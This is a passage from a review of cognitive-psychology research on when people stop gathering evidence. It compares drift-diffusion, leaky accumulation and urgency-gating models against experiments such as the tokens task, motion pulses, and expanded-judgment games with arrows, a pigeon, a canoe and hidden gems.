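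The added measurements also made it less likely that a variable drift rate would be mistaken for a falling bound. Rasanan and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets with fixed bounds and variable drift rates, then fitted models in which the bound could fall but the drift rate could not vary. The estimated rate of fall was about zero in more than three-quarters of the data sets and above 0.1 in only 5%. The two explanations can therefore be distinguished, but often not in experiments that record only choices and response times.

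Model recovery is most useful when the simulations match the experiment's number of trials, deadline and rules for discarding responses. It should test data simulated with both fixed and falling bounds, since a procedure can favour the falling bound, as Ritz and colleagues found, or penalise it so heavily that a slight fall goes unnoticed. Changing how much the same people lose by taking longer to decide, as Kira and colleagues did, also helps, because a rival explanation must then account for the resulting change in behaviour as well as the slow errors.

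These models need many trials to estimate a bound, so even a sound comparison mainly captures a rule averaged over trials, as *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules* (2026) points out. If someone holds out for a count of 5 and then abruptly gives up, sooner on some trials than on others, the fitted bound could slope gently downwards.

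## Does early evidence still count at the end?

The models also differ in how much early evidence counts at the end of a decision. It counts in full if evidence accumulates without leak, but under urgency gating most of its effect has faded by then.

### Steady evidence and changing evidence

Most experiments hide this difference because they show the same evidence throughout a trial. Once the filter has settled, growing urgency raises the filtered evidence just as a running total would rise. Cisek, Puskas and El-Murr pointed this out when they proposed urgency gating in 2009, as Winkel, Keuken and colleagues (2014) explain in *Early evidence affects later decisions*. So even a close fit between an accumulation model and data from such an experiment does not show that people accumulated evidence. *Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making*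 notes that researchers often infer accumulation from such fits anyway, although models with little or no accumulation can fit the same kind of data.

The two models do treat noise differently, so the distribution of response times might still distinguish them. In a second paper from 2015, Hawkins, Wagenmakers, Ratcliff and Brown argued that a long tail of slow responses points to accumulation and a symmetrical distribution to urgency. Thura and Cisek replied in *On the difference between evidence accumulator models and the urgency gating model* (2016), treating the two models as ends of a continuum, with leak and urgency each varying in strength. Researchers at Vanderbilt University later simulated thousands of models from this continuum. Long tails came almost only from models in which accumulation outweighed urgency, but short tails came from both kinds. The three human data sets they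 checked had long tails, which counts against pure urgency gating. The one monkey data set had a short tail, which either kind of model could produce.

Evidence that changes during a trial gives a better test, because a model with a short memory soon stops being affected by evidence from before the change. The same researchers simulated about a thousand data sets with steady evidence and a similar number in which the evidence reversed direction after 0.2 seconds in some trials, all with known leak and urgency. They could not recover either value from the steady data sets, but they could usually tell high, medium and low values apart in the data sets with reversals.

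### The tokens task

Cisek, Puskas and El-Murr designed a task in which the evidence changes in steps that the experimenter can count.

1. Fifteen tokens, which are simply dots, sit in a circle in the middle of a screen. There is an empty circle on either side.
2. Every 200 milliseconds, one token jumps to the left or the right circle.
3. The person predicts which circle will hold more tokens after all fifteen have jumped, and can answer at any time.
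4. The remaining tokens then jump quickly and reveal the correct answer, so answering early saves time.

At any moment the experimenter can calculate the success probability, the chance that a given circle will end up with more tokens. To win, circle A needs at least eight of the fifteen, so circle B must end with seven or fewer. If B already holds b tokens and c tokens have yet to jump, B can receive at most 7 − b of them. Each jump is as good as a coin flip, so in the formula that Barendregt and colleagues give for the task,

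chance that A wins = (c! / 2^c) × the sum of 1 / (k! (c − k)!) for k from 0 to the smaller of c and 7 − b

where k is the number of remaining tokens that go to B. A lead of three tokens is worth more the later it occurs.

| Tokens in A and B | Tokens still to jump | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 12 | 81% |
| 5 and 2 | 8 | 86% |
| 7 and 4 | 4 | 94% |
| 8 and 5 | 2 | 100% |

Someone who always answered at a lead of three would therefore be more confident in late answers than in early ones. In the random walk with known difficulty, however, a given lead implies the same odds of being correct whenever it is reached.

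Many trials are random, but the experimenter scripts some. In easy trials, nearly all the tokens go to one side, and in ambiguous trials they split evenly until just before the end. The "bias-for" and "bias-against" trials are the most useful for testing memory. In a bias-for trial, the first three tokens jump to the side that will win and the next three to the other side. A bias-against trial reverses that order. In both, each side has three tokens after six jumps, and most of the remaining tokens go to the winning side. From then on the screen looks the same in both kinds of trial, so any difference in behaviour has to come from the person's memory of the first six jumps.

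Cisek and colleagues found no difference in timing, which they took as support for urgency gating. Urgency gating predicted equal times, whereas their accumulation model predicted that people would take longer in bias-against trials.

That conclusion depends on what their accumulation model added up. It summed the success probability after each jump and kept counting each state of the screen for as long as it lasted. The size of the lead is a simpler stand-in for that probability. In a bias-for trial, the lead of the side that eventually wins goes 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, which adds up to 9, while in a bias-against trial the sum is −9. An accumulator that adds these numbers starts the second half of the trial with a large advantage in the first case and a large handicap in the second.

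But Winkel and colleagues object that the lead is already a running total. Because the tokens stay in view, the screen shows the sum of all the evidence so far, and a model that accumulates that sum counts the early tokens several times. If a person counts each token once, as it jumps, the total after six tokens is three minus three, or zero, in both kinds of trial. The Vanderbilt researchers reanalysed the task with the jumps as the evidence and found that accumulation and urgency gating then predicted nearly the same decision times. The original result does rule out the possibility that people repeatedly add the current lead to their total, but it doesn't distinguish someone who has accumulated perfectly from someone who forgets everything and looks at the screen again before answering.

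Cisek argues that people should count only what is new in each sample, which is close to this view. In the tokens task, each jump is the new information, and the jumps add up to the lead on the screen.

### Tokens that vanish

One way to avoid the objection is to hide the tokens after they jump. Researchers in Rome did this in 2021 with 15 people, who each completed six blocks of the usual task and six in which every token disappeared 200 milliseconds after it jumped, so that people could know the score only by remembering it. They answered sooner when the tokens disappeared (after 1.21 seconds on average, compared with 1.47) and were right less often (68% of the time, compared with 73%).

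| | First tokens favoured the winning side | First tokens opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens stayed visible | 1.85 seconds | 1.81 seconds |
| Tokens vanished | 1.83 seconds | 1.65 seconds |

With visible tokens, the order of the first six again made no difference to when people answered, with odds of about 4 to 1 in favour of no difference. With vanishing tokens, the order did affect timing, with odds of about 17 to 1 in favour of an effect. Surprisingly, people answered sooner when the first tokens had pointed the wrong way. They also answered on weaker evidence, with an average success probability of 80% compared with 86%.

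Forgetting explains the direction of the effect. Suppose a person loses a tenth of the remembered lead with each new token. In a bias-against trial, three tokens for the losing side come first, then three for the winning side. The earlier three have faded more, so the person enters the second half remembering a lead of about 0.7 tokens for the winning side, although the true score is level. In the opposite order, the person remembers an equal lead for the losing side.

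The researchers fitted an urgency-gating model in which the evidence came from a leaky memory. It predicted the average decision time almost exactly for correct answers and to within 26 milliseconds for errors. An accumulation model with the same leaky memory was off by 72 and 115 milliseconds and did not reproduce the difference between the two kinds of trial. The researchers concluded that people do not accumulate evidence even when the task requires memory.

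The experiment is good evidence for leak, and for an urgency signal acting on what people remember. It does not rule out a leaky accumulator that counts each token once and has a falling bound, because that model would be nearly the same as the winning one. The winning model's memory is already a running total of the jumps, with some leak. The losing model accumulates that total a second time, which is the double counting that Winkel and colleagues had criticised.

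The experiment also shows people accepting weaker evidence as time passes. With visible tokens, they answered easy trials after 1.23 seconds at an average success probability of 93%, and ambiguous trials after 1.59 seconds at 57%. They could have waited longer in the ambiguous trials, since the last token jumped only after about three seconds.

### Brief pulses of motion

Tokens are easy to see and count, so people may accumulate evidence only when it is noisy. Thura, Cisek and others tested this in 2012 with moving dots whose direction changed during the trial. They reported that differences in the early evidence had no effect on later decisions, as urgency gating predicts.

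Earlier experiments with monkeys had suggested the opposite. Alexander Huk and Michael Shadlen showed two monkeys a 100-millisecond burst of motion and found that it influenced choices made 200 to 800 milliseconds later. In another experiment, by Roozbeh Kiani, Timothy Hanks and Shadlen, two monkeys had to wait until the dots disappeared before answering, and early motion contributed more to their choices than late motion.

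Winkel and colleagues ran a similar test on people. They analysed data from 19 participants, who each completed 1,000 trials. On some trials, the dots moved together for the first 67 or 117 milliseconds, then at random until 200 milliseconds. The main motion then began, in either the same direction as the early pulse or the opposite one, and its direction determined the correct answer.

| Early motion | Average time of correct answers | Errors |
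|---|---|---|
| 117 milliseconds, opposite direction | 1.231 seconds | 19% |
| 67 milliseconds, opposite direction | 1.228 seconds | 17% |
| None | 1.220 seconds | 16% |
| 67 milliseconds, same direction | 1.184 seconds | 12% |
| 117 milliseconds, same direction | 1.187 seconds | 12% |
| Continuous from the start, same direction | 1.156 seconds | 9% |

A motion pulse lasting a tenth of a second changed the error rate by up to seven percentage points, depending on its direction. On trials with no main motion, people chose the direction of the pulse 55% to 57% of the time, even though they answered more than a second after it. Only seven of the 19 participants said afterwards that they had noticed any change of direction, and noticing made no difference to the results.

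Winkel and colleagues concluded that urgency cannot replace accumulation, but the urgency model they fitted had no filter. It used only the evidence present at each instant, so it could not have predicted that the pulse would affect any later decision. Matthew Carland, Thura and Cisek replied in 2015 that urgency gating could explain the data if the model included a filter with a 250-millisecond time constant.

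If seeing and moving take about 0.3 seconds, the average decision in the experiment ended about 0.8 seconds after the pulse. By then, a filter with a time constant of 250 milliseconds would keep 4% of the pulse, compared with 30% after 0.3 seconds. With such a filter, most of the effect on the averages would have to come from people's quicker decisions. Winkel and colleagues say their data can't rule out a small leak, so the disagreement is about a large one. They also think a falling bound may be needed to explain some decisions.

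Carland and others in Cisek's group later reported that the effect of a pulse depended on the policy people adopted in the task, which they explained by differences in the slope of urgency. This makes pulses harder to use as a test, because a pulse may have no effect simply because people waited a long time before they answered.

Another approach is to test whether people answer more accurately than they could without combining evidence. In *Temporal integration is a robust feature of perceptual decisions*, nine people saw sequences of five to ten tilted patterns and reported which way most of them leaned. Eight of the nine were more accurate than they could have been by relying on one pattern picked at random. Six did better than the best a person could do by waiting for a single pattern strong enough to decide on. So people do combine separate pieces of evidence. However, the experimenters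 set the length of each sequence, and the two strategies they ruled out involve no accumulation at all. The results therefore don't show whether people remember early evidence perfectly or gradually lose it, as a leaky filter would.

### Seventy people and five rates of change

Decisions in Winkel and colleagues' experiment were so quick that a filter might not have lost the pulse by the time people chose. Evans and colleagues therefore slowed people down. They tested 70 people on moving dots and excluded five for low accuracy. Each trial opened with a weak pulse of motion that rose and fell over about half a second. Then the main motion, which determined the right answer, grew from nothing to full strength at one of four rates, taking from about one second to more than four. The pulse could be congruent with the main motion, meaning in the same direction, or incongruent. A fifth condition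 had no main motion.

When the main motion builds up slowly, people take longer to answer, so the pulse has more time to leak away. The usual reasoning was that a slower build-up should shrink the pulse's effect under urgency gating but leave it unchanged under accumulation. If the pulse's effect does depend on the speed of the build-up, statisticians call this an interaction between the two.

Evans and colleagues found that slower build-ups made people slower and less accurate, and congruent pulses made them faster and more accurate, but the size of the pulse's effect did not depend on the build-up rate. Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predicted the data, favoured no interaction between pulse and rate by 19 to 1 for response times and 39 to 1 for accuracy. By the usual reasoning, this strongly supports accumulation without leak.

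They then reanalyzed the same data using a method that researchers had used to detect leak. They grouped the responses into half-second bands by response time and compared accuracy after congruent and incongruent pulses within each band. The pulse had a large effect on quick answers, but the effect had vanished by about two seconds. Researchers would usually take this as evidence of leak.

Evans and colleagues fitted both models to the data and simulated responses from each to find out which conclusion was right. Both models predicted no interaction, and both predicted that the pulse would matter less in slower answers. Intuitively, each of these patterns had seemed to fit only one of the models.

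Urgency gating predicts no interaction because the pulse decays so quickly in the filter that it has hardly any effect at any rate of build-up, leaving little to shrink. The other surprise is that the effect of a pulse fades in slow answers even when nothing leaks, which is harder to believe without an example.

In the random walk with bounds at +5 and −5 and samples that are right with probability 0.6, suppose a congruent pulse starts the total at +1 and an incongruent one starts it at −1. Overall, decisions are right 93% of the time after a congruent pulse and 82% after an incongruent one. Sorting the decisions by length gives the following results.

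| Samples after the pulse | Right after a congruent pulse | Right after an incongruent pulse |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97% | 65% |
| 10 | 93% | 81% |
| 20 | 89% | 87% |
| 30 | 89% | 88% |

The total still includes the pulse in all these decisions. But the head start it gives often ends a decision early, so the decisions that last are mostly those in which later samples cancelled it. After twenty samples, the total has moved back and forth between the bounds so much that its starting point barely predicts where it will end. Evans and colleagues attribute the fading of the pulse's influence in their diffusion model to drift rates that vary between trials. That variation can add to the fading, but the walk produces it even with a constant drift rate.

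The models do differ in the size of the pulse effect and the overall spread of response times they predict. The effect was moderate to large in the data, and the diffusion model predicted a large effect, somewhat larger than the one in people's response times. It underestimated the typical time of correct answers by 27 milliseconds and accuracy by 0.4%. Urgency gating with a time constant of 100 milliseconds underestimated the typical time by 445 milliseconds and accuracy by 16%. It predicted too few slow responses and too many errors because the growing urgency signal also multiplied the noise.

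When Evans and colleagues let the fitting procedure choose the time constant, the urgency-gating model improved but still did worse overall than the diffusion model. It did at least as well as the diffusion model in the condition with no main motion, and it better predicted the very fastest responses on congruent trials. Both models did badly on errors. The experiment is strong evidence against a memory of 100 milliseconds and weaker evidence against a longer one.

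Evans and colleagues fitted the threshold but fixed the slope of the urgency signal. Supporters of urgency gating have objected to the fixed slope, but this objection has little force because, when urgency starts at zero, doubling the slope has the same effect as halving the threshold. A better objection is that urgency need not start at zero. When it does, no amount of evidence can trigger a response at the very beginning, and urgency is twenty times as high at two seconds as at a tenth of a second. A signal that started higher and grew more slowly would amplify late noise much less.

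### Letting leak and urgency vary separately

Philip Smith and Roger Ratcliff showed in 2022 that urgency gating can be rewritten as a diffusion model with a collapsing threshold, and vice versa, so there is little point in asking which of the two describes people. Researchers can instead use one model and estimate both how fast evidence leaks and how fast urgency grows from the same data.

The Vanderbilt researchers built such a model. A leaky total x changes over each short interval dt by

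dx = (E − Lx) dt + noise

and the person chooses when x × (1 + kt) reaches a constant threshold. L is the leak rate, and 1/L is the time constant of the memory. The urgency ratio, k, is how fast urgency grows relative to its starting level. If k is 0, urgency never changes, and with no leak either, this is the ordinary drift-diffusion model. If k is very large, the starting level hardly matters and the model becomes standard urgency gating. With k at 1 and time in seconds, a person needs half as much evidence after one second as at the start, and a third as much after two.

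The researchers estimated both quantities in four experiments with about 30 people each. Participants saw a flickering grid of orange and blue squares and judged which colour was more common. On half the trials the majority colour switched after 150 to 350 milliseconds, and nobody told them this could happen. When the researchers later asked them to detect the switches, they did little better than chance. In the fourth experiment the colours stood for the chances of winning or losing five imaginary dollars, and participants decided whether to accept the gamble.

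| Experiment | Urgency ratio, k | Time constant of the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of evidence varied | About 1 | 200 to 250 milliseconds |
| Time of the switch varied | 1.6 | About 250 milliseconds |
| Both varied | 0.95 | About 250 milliseconds |
| Gambles | 1.5 | 180 milliseconds |

These estimates put people between the two standard models. Urgency grew, but less steeply than in standard urgency gating, and the memory was about as short as Cisek's group had proposed. The evidence for urgency was stronger in the first experiment, where a model with leak but no growth in urgency fitted much worse than the full model. In the second experiment, it fitted about as well.

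The short memory is hard to reconcile with what Evans and colleagues found, and the model's third result, that the early colours changed how strongly people responded to the later ones, may partly explain why. When weak evidence for orange was followed by strong evidence for blue, the drift rate after the switch was only about a third of what strong evidence normally produced. When strong evidence for orange was followed by weak evidence for blue, the total kept drifting towards orange. The effect was larger the longer the early colours had lasted.

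Early evidence therefore influenced the end of the decision, even though the estimated memory was short. The researchers interpret this influence as a change in how people perceive the later evidence. But they fitted the drift rate after a switch freely, so a weaker fitted rate could instead reflect early evidence that people had not forgotten. In that case, the true memory would be longer than 250 milliseconds.

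People may also keep using evidence for longer when it arrives in distinct pieces. In *Indecision and recency-weighted evidence integration in non-clinical and clinical settings*, participants drew evidence one piece at a time and chose when to stop. They were more likely to stop if the latest draw had strengthened the case for one option, and also if the case was already strong before that draw. They also became more likely to stop as the number of draws grew, even after accounting for the evidence, as they would with an urgency signal. Older evidence seems to have still counted, but less than the latest change, with a statistical weight of 0.52 compared with 0.83.

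## What happens when the evidence at the moment of choice is visible

Researchers who fit models to response times have to estimate the bound, the drift rate and the non-decision time together, and an error in one distorts the others. An expanded-judgment task avoids most of this estimation by presenting evidence in separate visible pieces, such as arrows or test results, and letting the participant decide after each piece whether to stop. The experimenter records every piece and can count the evidence the participant had seen when they chose.

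When anyone can see the evidence, the experimenter also sets the drift rate, and the best bound is the same for everyone. Khodadadi, Fakhari and Busemeyer (2018) point out in *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes* that people differ in how well they see moving dots and get better with practice, so the best bound in those tasks differs between people and shifts during the experiment. Researchers still have to estimate non-decision time when the evidence is visible, because one or two more pieces of evidence may appear between the decision and the key press.

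Variation between trials is also less of a problem. Suppose someone uses a fixed bound of 2 in half of their decisions and 5 in the other half, and each sample is right 60% of the time. Nearly all the decisions that last more than ten samples will have the bound of 5, so the average evidence at stopping will rise with time. This kind of variation therefore can't explain a fall.

### Accepting a lead after turning it down

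In a typical early experiment, participants imagined they were physicians deciding which of two diseases a patient had. They bought tests one at a time. Each test cost the same and pointed to the right disease with the same known probability, so the best policy was to stop testing once the results for one disease outnumbered the results for the other by a fixed amount.

*Psychological Models of Deferred Decision Making* (Busemeyer and Rapoport, 1988) cites four earlier studies in which people settled for less evidence the more observations they had bought. Two of these are Sanders and Ter Linden (1967) and Pitz, Reinhold and Geller (1969). In the 1969 study, people often stopped late in a sequence with the results tied.

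Pitz and colleagues gave one group physical counters and made another keep track mentally, and both groups were equally willing to stop at a tie after a long inconclusive sequence. So people probably don't stop at ties because they have lost count. Pitz and Barrett tested whether people find a lead of 2 more convincing when it comes from a larger sample. They gave people free samples of different sizes that implied the same odds, and the sample size had little effect on how many more observations people bought. People may therefore lower their criterion because of what they have spent on a case rather than how many results they have seen.

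Busemeyer and Rapoport ran two experiments with tests that were right 65% of the time. Nine people took part, one in both experiments, and each diagnosed 1,125 patients per experiment. In the second experiment, the screen showed the number of positive and negative results before every choice. The table shows how often people stopped testing in the condition where every test cost the same. A plus sign marks a result favoring the disease that was ahead, and a minus sign marks a result favoring the other one.

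| Results so far, earliest first | Lead | How often people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| + + | 2 | About 10% |
| + + − + | 2 | About 38% |
| + − + + | 2 | About 39% |
| − + + + | 2 | About 44% |
| + + + − | 2 | About 6% |
| Two of each, in any order | 0 | Almost never |

The second row is the most informative because it shows people turning down a lead of 2 after two tests, then often accepting the same lead two tests later, with the same patient. Someone with a fixed bound could not do this, even if the bound changed from one patient to the next. Random lapses are an unlikely explanation, because they would also have ended some of the tied sequences, and because people chose the disease with more results in its favour more than 99% of the time.

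Busemeyer and Rapoport infer from the differences between the four-test sequences that recent results counted for more. That may be partly right, but people who had seen three results in a row for one disease without stopping were probably waiting for a larger lead with that patient, which would also make them reluctant to stop at a lead of 2.

The most promising stopping rule they compared was to stop once the expected loss from a wrong answer is no greater than the total cost of the tests, including those already bought and the next one. In the first experiment, an error cost 25 cents and each test in the constant-cost condition cost a quarter of a cent. A lead of 4 leaves a 7.8% chance of error, or an expected loss of 1.9 cents, so under this rule a person would accept it only after eight tests. A person would accept a lead of 3 after thirteen tests and a lead of 2 after twenty-two. The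 best policy was to stop at a lead of 4 every time, because money already spent is gone whatever the person does next. If people follow something like this rule, their criterion falls because they count costs they can't recover, not because they infer that a slow case is probably a hard one.

The groups were small and the participants highly practised, several of them graduate students in psychology. But the test needs no model fitting, and all nine participants showed the pattern.

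### Six experiments with arrows and flashes

Malhotra and colleagues tested whether people lower their criterion more when there is more reason to, in six experiments with 24 people each. In the first, a Pacman-like creature stood at a fork in a path, with a reward along one branch. An arrow appeared every 200 milliseconds, and participants could watch as many as they liked before choosing. Each game lasted a fixed time, so a slow decision left less time for others, and a wrong choice was followed by a pause of ten seconds instead of three.

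In the easy games each arrow was right with probability 0.7, and in the difficult games with probability 0.5. A picture of an elephant or a penguin showed participants which kind of game they faced. In mixed games a wall hid the animal, and half the trials were easy and half difficult. The best bound is constant in the easy games but falls as the trial goes on in the mixed ones.

The researchers used every choice to wait or stop, not just the final lead. They estimated how the chance of stopping depended on the lead and the number of arrows, then drew the line along which stopping and waiting were equally likely. The slope of this line is their measure of how fast the criterion falls. They compared easy games only with mixed-game trials that had informative arrows, so the arrows were equally informative in both and only the participants' uncertainty about them differed.

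In the other five experiments, patterns flashed to the left or right of a central cross. Some of these experiments had flashes every 50 milliseconds, and some had the same pause after right and wrong answers.

| Experiment | Chance that a cue is right | Time between cues | Pause after right and wrong answers | Slope in mixed games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 or 0.5 | 200 ms | 3 s and 10 s | 16° steeper |
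| 2a | 0.72 or 0.5 | 200 ms | 3.3 s and 10 s | 16° steeper |
| 2b | 0.72 or 0.5 | 50 ms | 0.8 s and 2.5 s | 12° steeper |
| 2c | 0.72 or 0.5 | 200 ms | 10 s and 10 s | 18° steeper |
| 2d | 0.72 or 0.5 | 50 ms | 2.5 s and 2.5 s | 7° steeper, not significant |
| 3 | 0.9 or 0.6 | 50 ms | 3.5 s and 3.5 s | 10° less steep |

The last column compares mixed games with games of a single difficulty. In the third experiment, no trials were hopeless, and the best bound in mixed games rises slightly. People's criterion did not rise, but it fell less than in games with only the harder trials. So in all six experiments the slope moved in the direction the theory predicts, though the evidence is weaker for the versions with fast flashes or equal pauses.

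The theory does less well on games with a single difficulty, where the criterion should stay constant. In the easy games of the first experiment, the criterion fell at an average slope of about 11 degrees, so the required lead dropped by one for roughly every five arrows. A model in which time mattered described 13 of the 22 people better in those games, and a fixed bound described 8 better. In the mixed games, the counts were 15 and 4. The slope is unlikely to come from people lowering a constant bound once, partway through the session, because they did not decide significantly faster in the second half of the experiment.

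Malhotra and colleagues think people fell short of the best policy because this reduced their earnings only slightly. In the easy games of the first experiment, the formulas for the random walk give a best policy of stopping at a lead of 3. Someone who starts with a bound of 4 and lowers it by one for every five arrows earns only about 2% less. Raising the bound can reduce earnings far more. The lead grows by 0.4 per arrow on average, so if the required lead grew by 0.5 per arrow, some decisions might never end. Someone unsure of the best bound is therefore safer lowering it over time than raising it.

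This may also explain why the pauses mattered. The length of the pause after a right answer changes how much a person loses by departing from the best policy, though not the policy itself. With equal pauses, the loss from an unnecessarily steep fall was smaller, and people's slopes differed less reliably between easy and mixed games.

A timer or a growing urgency signal could produce most of these declines in the criterion. Neither easily explains why the criterion fell less in the third experiment when difficulty varied, because both depend only on elapsed time.

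### A pigeon that shows the running total

In the arrow game, participants had to keep the count in their heads. *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules* describes a task in which the screen shows the running total. A pigeon starts in the middle of the screen and takes a step every 200 milliseconds, wandering towards one of two piles of seeds. Participants press a key to say which pile it will reach. The pigeon's distance from the centre when they press the key is the bound on that trial, so the researchers don't have to average over trials to find it.

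The researchers recruited three groups of 60 people online. Each block of trials ended after 600 steps, so waiting longer on one trial left time for fewer trials. To allow for non-decision time, they looked back up to four steps from each key press and chose the delay at which the pigeon was most often on the side the person picked. They also corrected for a bias in very short decisions, in which the pigeon's position depends heavily on the size of its first steps.

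When all the trials in a block were equally hard and an error cost four coins, the bound was nearly flat. Some people guessed after a step or two. Beyond that, the typical bound fell by a hundredth of a standard deviation per step, a statistically significant decline. Each person's bound varied from trial to trial no more than expected if it were fixed and the researchers had measured it imprecisely.

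People set higher bounds when errors cost four coins than when errors carried no penalty. When the penalty was instead a loss of 30 steps, they kept their bounds about the same, and the height of the bound made little difference to earnings in that block. People who were cautious in one block tended to be cautious in the next.

People also responded to the quality of the evidence if they knew it in advance. The pigeon moved towards the correct pile by an average of 0.05 per step in the harder blocks and 0.15 in the easier ones, where 1 is the distance to the edge of the screen. The random part of each step had a standard deviation of 0.15 in both. When the pigeon is 0.2 to the right of centre, "right" therefore has a 71% chance of being correct in a hard block and 94% in an easy one. People sensibly waited for the pigeon to go further in the hard blocks. Their bounds were higher in hard blocks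 even at the same decision time, which a falling bound that ignored difficulty could not explain.

A second group saw easy and hard trials in random order. Their bounds were similar for both and did not fall more steeply than when difficulty was constant. The bounds fell by 0.002 per step in the mixed block and by 0.012 in a block of medium difficulty, and the difference was not significant. If these figures are in screen distance, like the paper's other bounds, the bound in the medium block fell by 0.12 over ten steps. That is a noticeable drop when the best bounds are around 0.4, so "nearly flat" may describe the mixed block better than the medium one.

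As in the earlier example of a mixed series, a level bound still allows later answers that are less likely to be correct. With equal numbers of easy and hard trials, a pigeon that is 0.3 from the centre after three steps has an 88% probability of heading for the pile on that side. At the same distance after twelve steps, the probability is 79%.

For the third group, the evidence became stronger or weaker partway through each trial, and an on-screen countdown showed when the change would come. The best adjustment depended on where a person's bound had been before the change. People tended to move their bounds in the direction that would earn them more, although the correlations were modest (0.34 when the evidence improved and 0.26 when it got worse). Their bounds before the change were much the same as in blocks without one. So people can adjust their bounds mid-decision, at least when they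 know the evidence is about to change.

### Why the results differ

Malhotra and colleagues found steeper slopes when difficulty was mixed, but the pigeon experiment did not. The results may differ because five of Malhotra and colleagues' six experiments included trials on which the cues were worthless, while the pigeon's steps always gave some information. A single step went the right way about 63% of the time on hard trials and 84% on easy ones. In Malhotra and colleagues' third experiment, the closest match, cues were right 60% or 90% of the time, and the criterion again did not fall faster when difficulty was mixed.

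The best bound in the mixed pigeon block is less clear. The researchers calculated that a person who could recognise difficulty at once should use a lower bound on hard trials. If a shared bound should move towards the best bound for hard trials as time passes, this suggests that it should fall somewhat. But their simulations for that block compared only bounds that stayed fixed within a trial, so they don't show how much a falling bound would have earned. The researchers suspect that many different bounds earned about the same reward, which would have given people little reason to adjust. According to the methods section, participants received a $1 bonus for each block in which they earned at least 80% of what the best bound would have brought, and nothing extra for doing better. Malhotra and colleagues paid for each reward and gave the top scorer about $25.

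The results from tasks with a single difficulty are harder to reconcile. The criterion fell clearly in the arrow game but only slightly in the pigeon task. The people with counters in 1969 stopped at ties even though they had nothing to remember, so forgetting may not explain the difference, although the arrows vanished and the pigeon's position stayed visible. The penalty for an error may matter more. A wrong answer led to a ten-second pause in the arrow game, whereas in the pigeon block it lost people coins but no time. No experiment has yet varied these features one at a time.

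### The canoe and the hopeless trial

Khodadadi, Fakhari and Busemeyer used the canoe game described earlier, which also shows the running total. Each jump was 45 pixels. Typical decisions on the easy trials took more than three seconds, much longer than in most experiments with moving dots.

In one experiment, with 26 people in the analysis, a coloured face before each trial showed whether it would be easy or hard. On easy trials, a jump pointed to the correct answer with probability 0.65, and 20 coins were at stake. On hard trials, the probability was 0.51 and the stake was one coin. The best policy on hard trials was to guess at once. On easy trials, it was to hold the bound constant at about 155 pixels for about 13 seconds, then lower it quickly before the 15-second limit.

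People lowered their bounds well before that. Every type of model the researchers tried fitted better when the bound could change with time. A constant bound was too low for quick decisions and too high for slow ones, by a margin that grew by about 4 pixels per second. At that rate, the bound takes twelve seconds to fall by the size of one jump, so the decline was gradual.

By the last five blocks, 12 of the same 26 people had still not learned to guess immediately on hard trials, although a cue identified these trials and only one coin was at stake. People can apparently lower their criterion during a decision and still spend too long on trials where they should guess at the start.

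In a second experiment, with 20 people in the analysis, no cue showed which trials were hard. The best policy was then a single falling bound for all trials, but a two-stage rule fitted the choices of at least 17 people better. Under this rule, a person first watches for a while to see whether the canoe gets far from the centre. If it does, they treat the trial as easy and use a high bound. Otherwise they treat it as hard and use a low one. People using the best version of this rule would earn about 3% less than with the falling bound.

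This rule still lets people accept weaker evidence on slow trials, but the criterion drops in one step, after they conclude that a trial is hard. Many participants mistook more than half of the hard trials for easy ones. In the pigeon task, by contrast, people used much the same bound for both difficulties. The canoe task gave people more reason to use different bounds, because its hard trials were close to coin flips and worth a twentieth as much as the easy ones.

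### Uncovering gems on a phone

The largest set of decisions made with visible evidence comes from *Indecision and recency-weighted evidence integration in non-clinical and clinical settings*. In a phone game, 5,237 people uncovered as many of 25 hidden gems as they wished, then said which of two types was more common. They earned 100 points for a right answer and lost 100 for a wrong one.

People became readier to stop as the number of draws grew. This need not reflect an urgency signal, because someone who always waited for the same level of confidence would also stop at smaller leads later on. Here, as in the tokens task, a lead becomes more reliable as fewer pieces remain. If each hidden gem is equally likely to be of either type, the type ahead by 3 has a 75% chance of being the overall majority after five gems and a 94% chance after twenty-one. The laboratory version, with 105 people,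 showed the same effect of the number of draws, but each game there ended without warning after 4 to 8 or 10 to 14 draws, and people lost a point if they had not answered by then, so it was sensible to accept weaker evidence as the game went on.

The phone game is better evidence about how people weigh what they see. All the uncovered gems stayed on the screen, so forgetting cannot explain why people gave extra weight to the latest one. This complicates the whole method, because the total an experimenter counts on the screen may differ from the total the person is using.

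People with more obsessive–compulsive symptoms uncovered slightly more gems before deciding. The number of draws affected their decisions about as much as other people's, although the researchers had expected them to have a weaker urgency signal. They responded less to the evidence, particularly to the latest change in it. So a person can be slow to decide even if the amount of evidence they require falls as they deliberate.

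### From the screen to the head

Showing people the total separates the rule for stopping from gathering evidence, whereas in most real decisions people do both at once. The 1969 experiment with counters is the most direct test of whether this separation matters. People who kept the total in their heads stopped in the same way as people who could see it, which suggests that they used a similar rule. But even those who kept the total in their heads received their samples from an external source.

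Speed is probably not the main obstacle to lowering decision bounds. Khodadadi and colleagues suggest that people who judge moving dots in under a second may not have time to lower their bounds. But when Malhotra and colleagues flashed a cue every 50 milliseconds, decisions took about a quarter to half a second, and the bound still fell on average. Estimates of the bound are rougher at that speed because about four more flashes appear between the decision and the key press.

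Pay may partly explain why these results differ from those of the response-time studies that favour a fixed bound. Malhotra and colleagues note that most of the human data sets in the comparison by Hawkins and colleagues came from tasks in which rewards did not depend on performance, so participants had little to gain from any particular bound. But pay alone is not enough to make bounds collapse, since participants in the pigeon experiment earned bonuses and their bounds hardly fell.

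Someone who weighs evidence in their head also has to judge how reliable each sample is as they go, which most of these participants already knew. They therefore learn more from a long delay about how difficult the case is, and have more reason to lower their criterion. They may also count the same consideration twice, or run out of new ones and stop at a small lead because they have nothing left to add. In the arrow game, another arrow always came, so a person who stopped at a small lead had chosen to do without it.

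## Does the criterion fall over minutes of thought?

Nearly all the experiments measured decisions that took a few seconds and used evidence shown on a screen. Researchers have studied the trade-off between speed and accuracy extensively in perception and movement, but Dzionara and Witzig (2024), in *Behavioral Time Choices in Speed-Accuracy Trade-offs*, note that there is little evidence on more deliberate decisions. Most research on longer thought comes from psychologists who study metacognition, meaning how people monitor and control their own thinking. They give people problems, time them and ask how sure they are of their answers, but don't count the evidence people use.

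### Working until sure enough

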